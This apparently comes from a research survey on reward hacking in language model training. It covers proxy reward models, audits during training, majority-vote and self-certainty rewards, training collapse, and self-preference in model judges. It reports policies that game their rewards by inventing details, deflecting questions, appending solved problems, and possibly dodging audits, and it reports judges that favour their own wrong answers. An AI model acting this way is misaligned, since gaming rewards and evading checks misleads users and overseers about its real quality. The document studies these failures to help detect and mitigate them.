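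Aouad and colleagues tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public dataset of chatbot conversations and used the gold model to label pairs of answers. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these labelled pairs. For each proxy, they then found the n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward on 128 new prompts.

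For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and a line in log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to separate them. Lines in √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better than all three alternatives. When Aouad and colleagues added realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, √(log M) still explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, though log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

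The returns to extra data diminish steeply, though the exact form is less certain. The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, so the variety of prompts grew along with M. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold model to locate each peak. Developers who see only the proxy score have no such signal for when to stop.

### Reward without quality behind it

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measure how much of a policy's proxy gain is real. They borrow the economic idea of rent, income a firm obtains from a regulator without creating anything of value. The policy is like the firm, and the proxy reward model is like the regulator.

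To compare proxy and gold reward, Wang and colleagues first put them in a shared unit. They collected answers from three starting policies, then rescaled every reward model to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on this common set. Rent is an answer's normalised proxy reward minus its normalised gold reward. The capture index describes the change over a training run:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in proxy reward)

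If the proxy rises by 2 standard deviations and gold reward by 1, the index is 0.5. It is 0 if gold reward rises as much as the proxy, 1 if gold reward does not change, and above 1 if gold reward falls.

The capture index depends on how the scores are normalised. In the earlier best-of-100 example, half of the raw proxy gain reflected a real gain in quality. After normalisation, the proxy gain is 2.51 and the quality gain is 1.77, so the index is 0.29. For normally distributed scores, best-of-n gives an index of 1 minus the correlation between proxy and gold reward, however many answers it samples. The proxies that Wang and colleagues used in reinforcement learning had a correlation of about 0.71 with gold reward, so ordinary noise alone would give an index of about 0.29. Their best-of-n results at a KL divergence of 4 nats were close to this, ranging from 0.24 to 0.37.

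Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen and Llama policies for 600 steps against proxy reward models from the same two families. The gold reward was the average score from two 8-billion-parameter reward models. The final capture index was 0.41 and 0.43 for the Qwen policies, and 0.61 and 0.66 for the Llama policies. They attribute the difference to the weaker Llama starting policy, which left less real quality to gain. Using a policy and proxy from the same family raised the scores slightly but did not make the proxy easier to exploit.

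Gold reward levelled off in these runs and fell only slightly. In the first run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while proxy reward kept rising. The capture index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. Across all runs in the main experiment, gold reward ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, and gold reward fell more in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty. Despite the penalty, the final policies had moved 112 to 261 nats from their starting points, compared with at most 4.5 nats for best-of-256 sampling.

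Training the proxy reward models on more comparisons reduced the problem. With best-of-n sampling over 64 answers, the average capture index was 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000.

### Opposite failures from equally accurate reward models

Wang and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the answers and rescored them to find out which features the proxies rewarded. With a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, formatting such as headings and bullet points accounted for 35% of the extra rent. Under the Llama proxy, formatting accounted for at most 4%, and lists of external resources for about 5%. Length was associated with 14% to 30% of the rent, depending on the run, but this estimate is correlational and overlaps with the effect of formatting.

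Wang and colleagues then asked the policies about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, companies and other things, and asked them 300 ordinary factual questions. The two proxies were equally accurate on held-out comparisons (79.8%), but training against them produced opposite failures. All figures except the capture index are percentages.

| Policy | Proxy | Capture index | Invents details about nonexistent things | Leaves factual questions unanswered | Answers factual questions correctly |
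|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | – | 83 | 10 | 41 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 97 | 10 | 35 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 17 | 67 | 21 |
| Llama | None (before training) | – | 95 | 21 | 35 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 30 | 98 | 2 |

The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, so the policies learned to invent details. The Llama proxy came to give higher scores to answers that looked diligent, and the policies learned to deflect, typically by explaining how the user could look up the answer. Someone who tested only for fabrication would have concluded that training against the Llama proxy made the policies more honest. Neither the proxies' accuracy nor the capture index distinguishes the two failures. For the Qwen policy, the index is almost the same under both proxies.

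By contrast, training left the tendency to agree with users' mistakes almost unchanged. When a user suggested a wrong answer, both proxies gave about the same reward to answers that accepted it and answers that did not, although the gold models scored acceptance much lower. A flaw that a reward model does not penalise can therefore persist through training without growing, as long as it earns no extra reward.

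### Audits during training

Wang and colleagues also tested whether occasional checks with the gold models could limit rent. In each audited run, most answers received their proxy reward. With probability p, an answer instead received its gold reward, minus a penalty of F times any rent above a tolerance. They set the tolerance at the 90th percentile of rent in the starting policy's answers.

Three versions had the same expected fine, with p × F = 1. For example, if an answer's rent is 0.5 above the tolerance, the fine is 25 when p is 2% and 2.5 when p is 20%, but the expected fine is 0.5 in both cases. Gary Becker's simple 1968 economic model of deterrence predicts that all three versions deter equally well.

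Because the gold models now influenced training, Wang and colleagues measured success with two separate model judges, which compared the final policy's answers with the starting policy's on 300 prompts.

| Condition | Answers audited | Fine multiplier F | Judges prefer final policy | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | – | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Rare, severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
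| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Frequent, mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Gold reward, no fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| Gold reward on every answer | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −0.26 |

Frequent, mild audits did better than rare, severe ones. The judges' preference for the final policy rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare audits halved the capture index but hardly improved the answers. A lower index is weak evidence of quality here, because the audits directly reward the policy for lowering it. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to unstable training, because a few answers dominate each update when fines are rare and large.

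The results give only qualified support for frequent audits. Most of the improvement came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, and raising the rate from 5% to 20% added only half a point. More frequent audits also give the policy more gold reward to learn from, and using gold reward on every answer, without fines, produced the best result. At a 5% audit rate, gold reward without fines added 1.4 points, and fines added another 2.9. Wang and colleagues did not run the same comparison at 20%, so the separate contribution of fines at that rate is unknown.

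Targeted audits checked an answer whenever its proxy scored it much higher than a second proxy from the other model family did. They produced the best result among the partial audits, but per audit they helped about as much as random ones. The audit rate rose from a planned 5% to 8.2% because the two proxies disagreed more as training went on. Wang and colleagues found 3.6% more answers just below the audit threshold than under random audits, with an interval that just included zero. This may be an early sign that the policy was learning to avoid audits.

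Two common precautions did worse than no audits. The judges preferred the final policy 60.4% of the time with a length penalty, and 61.4% of the time when the reward was the lower of two proxies' scores.

### Other shapes of curve

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways true reward can change as best-of-n and related methods select more strongly for a high proxy score. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The outcome depends on how true reward changes from the bottom of the proxy's ranking to the top.

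Suppose an answer's true reward equals its percentile in the proxy's ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% of answers are worthless. A random answer then has an average true reward of 0.45. The highest-ranked of 4 answers averages 0.62, but the highest-ranked of 50 averages only 0.07. If the top 5% followed the same pattern as the rest, sampling more answers would always raise the average. In Wang and colleagues' best-of-n tests, gold reward did not start to fall at any n up to 256, even though the proxies were imperfect.

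Average true reward can change direction more than once as selection becomes stronger, although Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that rules this out for any bounded true reward function. For example, let u be an answer's percentile in the proxy's ranking and let the answer's true reward be u − u¹⁰ + 0.5u¹⁰⁰. Under best-of-n, average true reward rises to 0.53 at n = 3, falls to 0.31 at around n = 54, and climbs back towards 0.50. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-n if true reward changes direction at most once along the proxy's ranking. Otherwise, the first peak need not be the highest.

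When a peak exists, Khalaf and colleagues propose finding it with a sample of answers that have both proxy and true scores. Developers can then fix n at the peak or use soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random but favours those with high scores. In a test where Khalaf and colleagues reversed the proxy's ranking for the top 5% of 60,000 answers, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. The method needs some true scores, or a good substitute for them. When the proxy conflicted with true reward throughout, not optimising at all worked best.

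Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. They used a proxy reward that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, and did not depend on whether the answer was correct. During training, the smoothed proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% (chance level) to 7.2%.

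Most of the lost accuracy came from missing answers. The prompt asked the model to finish with a yes-or-no line, and the share of responses with such a line fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The proxy rewarded length up to about 308 words, but Sahoo and Shenk limited responses to 256 tokens, which is too short for that many words. Responses grew until they reached the limit, so many may have been cut off before the answer. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would show whether it had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. It was right on 65.7% of the roughly 35 test questions it did answer, but that is too few questions to show whether its legal reasoning had changed.

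This proxy was hand-written and the experiment had only one training run, so the size of the decline is weak evidence about learned reward models. The experiment does show how a reward for a superficial feature can interact with an unrelated technical limit to remove the one part of the output the user needed. Sahoo and Shenk had also built a warning score to detect responses that looked more lawyerly than they were. The score mostly measured length, so it rose almost to its maximum along with the proxy and stopped distinguishing good responses from bad ones.

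### What a gold reward model cannot show

The legal experiment could compare each answer with a known correct one. Gao, Aouad, Wang and their colleagues instead used gold reward models, which are themselves learned from preference data. Their experiments measure how far a proxy departs from a better-informed model of people's preferences. They do not measure any difference between those preferences and the principal's true reward.

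Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their work. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. In an online post about the paper, Gao (as leogao) adds that the mismatch they left out plausibly contains most of the difficulty of specifying the right objective.

The omission can lead an experimenter to overestimate how much of a gain is real. Suppose, in the best-of-100 example, that the gold score is true quality plus an error, and the proxy score is the gold score plus a second error, where true quality and the two errors are independent and standard normal. The answer with the highest proxy score then averages 4.34 on the proxy, 2.90 on the gold model and 1.45 in true quality. An experimenter who sees only the two scores would conclude that two-thirds of the gain is real, when only one-third is. Comparing the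 proxy with the gold model cannot reveal this overestimate, however many answers the experimenter samples, because the proxy has learned the gold model's error as if it were quality.

Checking one gold model against others helps only if their errors differ. Wang and colleagues' two gold models agreed on 91.4% of a set of test pairs, and model judges from two other companies agreed with the gold reward on about 85% to 87% of the pairs they decided. The results are therefore unlikely to reflect a quirk of one model family. But all of these models learned from human text and preferences, so they could all overrate answers that merely sound right.

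A policy can also get much worse at one kind of task while its average gold score stays high. When Wang and colleagues trained the Llama policy against the Llama proxy, average gold reward on general prompts ended close to its peak, but the share of factual questions the policy answered correctly fell from 35% to 2%. They detected the drop because those questions had known answers.

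## Rewards computed from a model's own confidence or agreement

Correct answers for checking a model are expensive to collect, and the hardest problems may have no known answers. Since 2025, researchers have therefore trained language models on questions alone, with a reward computed from the model's own outputs. This is the purest form of own-terms score, because it doesn't use even the annotators' choices that a reward model learns from.

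### Rewarding the most common answer

In majority-vote training, the model writes several responses to a question and a program extracts the final answer from each. A response receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise. Zuo and colleagues popularised the method in 2025 as test-time reinforcement learning, so named because a model can train this way on the questions it has to answer.

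Suppose a model writes eight responses, of which five give the answer 12, two give 15 and one gives 10. The five responses with the most common answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the rewards average 0.625, with a standard deviation of 0.48. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that subtracts the group's average from each reward and usually divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, is +0.77 for the five responses that answer 12 and −1.29 for the other three. GRPO makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so if the correct answer is 15, both correct responses become less likely.

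He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that, with a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy for this reward multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β). If β is 1 and the answer starts at 40%, repeating this three times raises its probability to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Each real update moves the model only part of the way to the best policy. If the most common answer stays the same and its probability keeps rising, the model ends up giving that answer every time. *Co-RL* (2026) similarly proves that, for a question with one right and one wrong answer, training on average moves the model towards whichever answer has a probability above 50%.

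When two answers start with similar probabilities, chance can decide between them. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) show that noise in the first few groups of samples settles most such contests. In one simulated question with ten options, the answer that started second won 30% of the time. They also trained three language models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the sets they kept training for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the winner on any of 1,792 decided questions. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) finds that sampling more randomly, by raising the temperature, doesn't stop the model from settling on one answer and changes only how fast it does so.

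### Rewarding confidence

Self-certainty measures confidence without comparing answers. At each step of a response, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Self-certainty is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's next-token distribution, averaged over the response. For a response of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, it is

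self-certainty = −(1 / (T × V)) × Σ log(V × p)

where the sum runs over every position in the response and every token in the vocabulary, and p is the model's probability for that token at that position.

With a vocabulary of four tokens, a uniform prediction scores 0. Probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% score 0.43, and probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% score 2.08. The score is the same whichever token gets the 97%, so a confident mistake scores as high as an equally confident correct step.

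*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes Intuitor, a training method whose only reward is self-certainty. In each training step, the model writes seven responses to each of 128 problems. Intuitor computes each response's self-certainty, standardises the scores within each group of seven, and uses GRPO to make the more confident responses more likely. If a group's scores average 20 with a standard deviation of 2, a response that scores 23 gets an advantage of +1.5, whether or not its answer is correct.

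Related methods reward low entropy (concentrated predictions) or a high probability for the whole response. A study by He and colleagues found that these rewards fail in different ways. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, which favours short responses, so the model learned to be too brief. Rewarding low average entropy per token favours predictable text, and the model padded its responses with repetition.

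### One hundred questions

Suppose the model gives its most common answer 60% of the time on each of 100 questions. That answer is correct on 70 questions. On the other 30, the model gives the correct answer 20% of the time. A random response is then correct 48% of the time (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%).

Suppose that majority-vote training continues until the model always gives the answer that was most common for each question before training. Agreement rises from 60% to 100%, and accuracy rises from 48% to 70%. The model has improved by 22 points, but the reward has risen by 40. On the 30% of questions where the most common answer was wrong, accuracy falls from 20% to zero. Eight attempts at one of these questions would have included a correct answer 83% of the time before training, but never do afterward.

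The reward is 1 on all 100 questions, so it can't show that 30 answers are wrong, or which ones. If the most common answer had been correct on only 40 questions, agreement would still have reached 100%.

### Early gains

The improvement in this example also occurs in practice. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics, with three different rewards. All figures are percentages.

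| Reward | GSM8K (mathematics) | MATH500 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval-O (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, training on the majority vote worked almost exactly as well as training on correct answers. Intuitor did slightly worse there but much better on code, which none of the runs had trained on. Part of the benefit may come from learning to respond in the right format. Intuitor raised the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but before training, the model mostly produced repetitive nonsense when given a chat-style prompt.

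Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the model could exploit the reward. When a fixed copy of the starting model computed self-certainty, the policy learned after about 100 steps to append an already solved problem to its answers, which raised its score while accuracy collapsed. When the current model computed the score, the run remained stable, and they concluded that updating the scorer along with the policy prevents this kind of exploitation. Later results from longer runs and other models contradict this conclusion.

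### Collapse

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, ran Intuitor with the current model as scorer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH and tested it on the MATH test set. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while accuracy fell from 73.43% to zero. In a run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy also fell to zero while self-certainty rose.

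In one example, the model has to add up the proper divisors of 284 (those smaller than 284), then do the same for the total. The Intuitor model answered correctly at its best checkpoint. At the final checkpoint, it worked out that 284 divided by 2 is 142 and repeatedly checked its list of divisors, but still left 142 out. This wrong response had a self-certainty of 101.60, compared with 93.74 for the earlier correct one.

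Lu and colleagues also construct a small example that shows how early gains can turn into losses. A model chooses a wrong answer 80% of the time, the correct answer 19% of the time and a second wrong answer 1% of the time. It is least certain about the text that follows the common wrong answer, more certain after the correct one and most certain after the rare wrong one. Rewarding self-certainty first moves probability from the common wrong answer to the correct one, which peaks at 52%. Probability then shifts to the rare wrong answer, and the chance of a correct answer falls towards zero.

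He and colleagues tested how general the pattern is, mostly with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and about 17,000 mathematics problems. On three competition benchmarks, majority-vote training at first matched or beat training on correct answers, but later accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tuned four training settings, including the strength of the KL penalty, for five confidence and agreement rewards. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline, and the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps (roughly four passes through the data).

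The model was also trained separately on each of 25 problems, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already favoured, whether right or wrong.

The results depend heavily on the starting model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models, using 1,024 training problems per run. Majority-vote rewards helped only the Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining. Qwen2.5-3B, which lacked that pretraining, improved on science questions for a while but collapsed after 500 steps, converging on a single output. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting tested.

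### Why more problems can make collapse worse

In experiments by He and colleagues, larger training sets made training less stable. They trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Runs with up to 128 problems were stable, and those with 512 or more collapsed. They also tested training on 32 problems chosen so that the most common answer was almost always wrong. The model settled on the wrong answers, but its accuracy on two other benchmarks improved.

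*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) uses shared parameters to explain how a model trained this way can end up giving every problem the same answer. Training on a problem strengthens the model's current answer to it, but also changes parameters that affect every answer, for example by making short answers or a particular number more likely. With N problems, each answer gets about 1/N of the training signal. The shared parameters receive signal from every problem, so a common drift grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. The model takes longer to settle on separate answers for a larger set of problems, which gives the drift more time to grow. If the drift grows large enough, the model gives every problem the same answer. Agreement is then perfect, but accuracy may be no better than that of a fixed guess.

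In Ding's simplest model, each problem has two possible answers and the model samples three responses at a time. Collapse begins when

λ² × N × G ≈ 2.6

where λ is how strongly the shared parameters affect each problem. G is larger when the model starts out less certain, and equals 0.51 if the preferred answer to each problem starts at 62%. With λ = 0.1, the critical number is then about 500 problems. With λ = 0.2, it is about 130. If the preferred answers start above 79%, a small shared drift shrinks and collapse doesn't occur.

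Ding also trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again. Predictions made before training ranked the runs by risk but underestimated how often they would collapse, partly because the network's internal features changed during training. The theory therefore explains the pattern better than it predicts the threshold for a real model.

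### Wrong votes, nearly correct updates

In the example of 100 questions, final accuracy can't exceed 70%, the initial accuracy of the most common answers. But in Zuo and colleagues' experiments with real models, majority-vote training raised average accuracy above the initial accuracy of the vote, as *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points out. The model must therefore learn things from some problems that correct its answers to others.

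Wilson and colleagues explain this by the way training combines the problems in a batch. A training step adds up each problem's gradient (the direction in which that problem would change the parameters) and applies the total to a shared network. In their measurements, with 64 to 128 problems per batch, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem, but wrong labels matter if the errors from many of them point in the same direction.

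If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of problems. Across 256 problems of equal weight, the errors add up to 16 times the size of one, while a component that all the problems share adds up to 256 times its size in one. If reasoning well requires similar changes on many problems, the useful part of the update soon outweighs the errors.

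Random errors in the reward show the same thing algebraically. Suppose that a correct response should earn r = 1 and a wrong one r = 0, but a fraction ε of rewards is flipped at random. The expected reward is

(1 − ε) × r + ε × (1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × r

Subtracting the group average removes the constant ε. With 20% of rewards flipped, the expected update is 60% as large as it would be with no flips and points in the same direction.

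To test the explanation, Wilson and colleagues computed the update under different rewards for the same responses. They compared updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and negative for opposing ones. Even two updates based on correct answers differ if they use different problems. For Qwen3-4B-Base, these had a cosine of 0.606, and a majority-vote update had a cosine of 0.600 with an update from correct answers on other problems. After correcting for the choice of problems, the cosine between majority vote and correct answers was between 0.997 and 1.013 on all five models they tested. (Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.)

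The table gives the corrected cosines for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Cosine with the update from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct answers, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct answers, flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct answers, flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.98 |
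| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | – | 0.90 |
| Response length | – | −0.42 |

The length rule flipped the rewards of the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, so every error pushed the model towards shorter responses. This did far more damage than randomly flipping the same share of rewards. Self-certainty also has a consistent bias, because it favours confident responses on every problem.

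The result depends on three conditions. Errors must be mostly unrelated across problems, which may not hold where a model has a widespread misconception. The batch must contain many varied problems, well above about 50 for Qwen3-4B-Base. The votes must come from the current model. Votes from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate but produced much less of the useful update.

The cosine comparison also leaves out problems on which every sampled response was wrong, because scoring against the correct answer then produces no update to compare with. Majority vote can still reinforce a wrong answer on these problems. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the comparison included 164 of the 256 problems in the batch.

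Majority-vote training and training on correct answers produced nearly identical updates at each step, but the resulting models differed. After 20 steps, Wilson and colleagues took the most common of 64 answers to each MATH500 problem. It was correct 77.2% of the time after majority-vote training and 84.5% after training on correct answers, up from 74.7% for the starting model. Errors from successive steps were slightly aligned, so they accumulated somewhat faster than random errors would. Ding's shared drift is an error of this kind, and 20 steps may be too few for it to dominate. The similar updates early in training are therefore compatible with the collapse that He and colleagues saw over hundreds of steps.

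### What would make the reward informative

A developer can infer accuracy from agreement only with separate evidence about whether the answers are correct. The most direct evidence is how often the model's most common answer is correct before training. If it is correct on 140 of 200 randomly chosen labelled questions, the estimate is 70%, give or take about 6 points. This is also an estimate of accuracy after training if the model settles on its initial most common answer to each question, but learning across questions can raise or lower the final accuracy.

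Better preparation can raise this starting point. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. Majority-vote training then produced substantial gains, although it had not helped the standard instruction-tuned version. It did not produce these gains when the solutions left out the reasoning.

Agreement is also more informative if different samples make different mistakes. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% evenly over 70 wrong answers. The correct answer will almost certainly win a large vote. If a common misconception instead leads to the same wrong answer 40% of the time, that answer will win, and taking more samples makes this more certain because the samples share a source of error, even though each is drawn afresh. *Co-RL* proposes taking the votes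 from a different model. The model being trained then moves towards the correct answer when the other model's vote is right, even if its own vote would be wrong. This helps only where the two models make different mistakes. Shared mistakes are also a central problem when one model judges another's answers.

Finally, developers can use outside labels to decide when to stop training. Lu and colleagues did this for the methods they compared with their own, keeping the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on MATH test problems. On Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy across 12 benchmarks rose from 39.2% before training to 43.5% with Intuitor, 43.7% with majority vote and 43.8% with correct answers. Label-free training can be almost as good as training on correct answers if developers use labels to stop it in time.

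The labelled set can be fairly small. In a version of Intuitor that discarded a random 10% of responses, accuracy fell from 73% at step 20 to 46% at step 40. A check on 200 labelled questions has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so it would easily detect that fall.

Lu and colleagues designed their method to make the choice of when to stop training less critical. It rewards a response only if its self-certainty is higher than that of most other responses across most of the range from its most to its least certain tokens. On Qwen3-1.7B, the final checkpoint, which was not selected for its accuracy, averaged 45.3% on the same benchmarks. Lu and colleagues don't prove that the method remains stable in longer training.

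He and colleagues propose comparing starting models by how long they take to collapse. They define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of majority-vote rewards match the rewards that correct answers would give. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training on correct answers. Finding the step under this definition requires correct answers, although He and colleagues describe the measure as needing none.

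## Language models judging their own or related models' answers

Majority votes work only if a program can check whether two answers match, which rules out essays, advice and most conversation. For these, developers often use a model judge, a language model that reads an output and grades it, mainly because it costs less than human grading. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues paid about $78 for two model judges to score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human annotators would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

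Setting up a judge takes little more than a prompt. Lambert reproduces the one from MT-Bench, an early test of chat models. It tells the model to judge two answers impartially, considering qualities such as accuracy and depth and ignoring the answers' order and length. The model writes a short explanation, then gives a letter for the better answer or for a tie. Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so careful evaluators run each comparison twice, with the order swapped the second time. A judge can also score a single answer or check it against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria such as whether a reply about chest pain tells the user to seek emergency care.

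### From verdicts to training

In AI feedback, a language model judge replaces human annotators. Its choices between answers train a reward model or, through direct preference optimisation, the policy. Its rubric verdicts can also serve directly as the reward in reinforcement learning.

In a self-rewarding loop, the policy judges its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had Llama 2 70B write answers, grade them and train on the resulting preferences over three rounds. The final model outperformed Claude 2 and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, but that leaderboard also uses a model as judge, so the result is weaker evidence of quality than it appears. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, warns that accurate rewards are hard to ensure when one model both writes and scores. One remedy it lists is averaging several scores from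 the same judge, but this doesn't remove errors the judge makes consistently.

Developers also use judges to choose between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) revisits a coding evaluation in which a judge read the code instead of running it. The trained checkpoints kept high scores even though many of their answers were not valid code. A syntax check, which takes very little compute, would have exposed the problem.

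### Separating self-preference from quality

A judge that usually picks its own answers may do so because they are better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore define self-preference as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior answer than an equally inferior one from another model.

Earlier researchers tried to exclude cases where the judge's own answer deserved to win by looking only at questions the judge had answered wrongly. If the judge voted for its own answer over a correct one, they counted the vote as bias. But a judge that cannot answer a question may also be unable to recognise the correct answer, so it might have voted for the same wrong answer if another model had written it.

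In January 2026, Roytburg and colleagues proposed a baseline that keeps the question and the correct answer but replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's. If a judge votes for its own wrong answers 50% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 45% of the time, its self-preference is 5 percentage points, not 50.

They applied the baseline to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The share that the baseline accounted for varied widely between judges, as these examples show.

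| Judge | Task | Votes for its own wrong answer (%) | Excess over other models' wrong answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics (MATH500) | 32.9 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics (MATH500) | 54.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 43.2 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2 | −17.8 |

Larger models tended to keep more of their measured bias, but they also made fewer mistakes, which left fewer cases to test. The figure for Qwen2.5 72B in mathematics comes from only 20 questions. Asking judges to reason step by step before voting did not reliably reduce the excess.

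The other model's answer might be wrong in a more obvious way, which would make the judge look biased. But Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only answers with the same mistake as the judge's. The baseline can also hide bias when the other model belongs to the judge's family, because the subtraction then removes any preference for the family as well.

Yang and colleagues instead compared answers of equal quality, using pairs that two separate judges had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a 10-point scale. They counted how often a model picked its own answer whichever answer came first, and subtracted a baseline, the rate at which it picked a given answer when both came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19% of the time, against 42%. Of the 20 models,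 eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed almost no difference.

This baseline averages over many models' answers. A judge that scores detailed answers highly, and also writes them, will therefore appear to favour its own answers even if it would score an equally detailed answer from another model just as highly.

### What rubrics fix

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether specific criteria remove the bias. Twelve models acted as both writers and judges. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the criteria were 5,685 unit tests, and the judge read the code and decided whether it would pass each one. Running the tests gave the correct verdicts.

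Pombal and colleagues looked at tests that the code had failed, and compared how often a judge wrongly marked its own code as passing with how often it did so for code from unrelated models. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this error with its own code. The ratio was 6.0 for gpt-oss-120b, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 1 for two of the three Gemma models.

GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio may reflect a small number of errors. If it wrongly passed 1% of other models' failures, it would wrongly pass 20% of its own. A strong model's bugs are also harder to spot, which could raise the ratio, but when Pombal and colleagues grouped problems by difficulty, the ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. A model may also misread a problem when writing the code and misread it again when judging. That repeated mistake wouldn't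 be favouritism, but it would inflate the score just as much.

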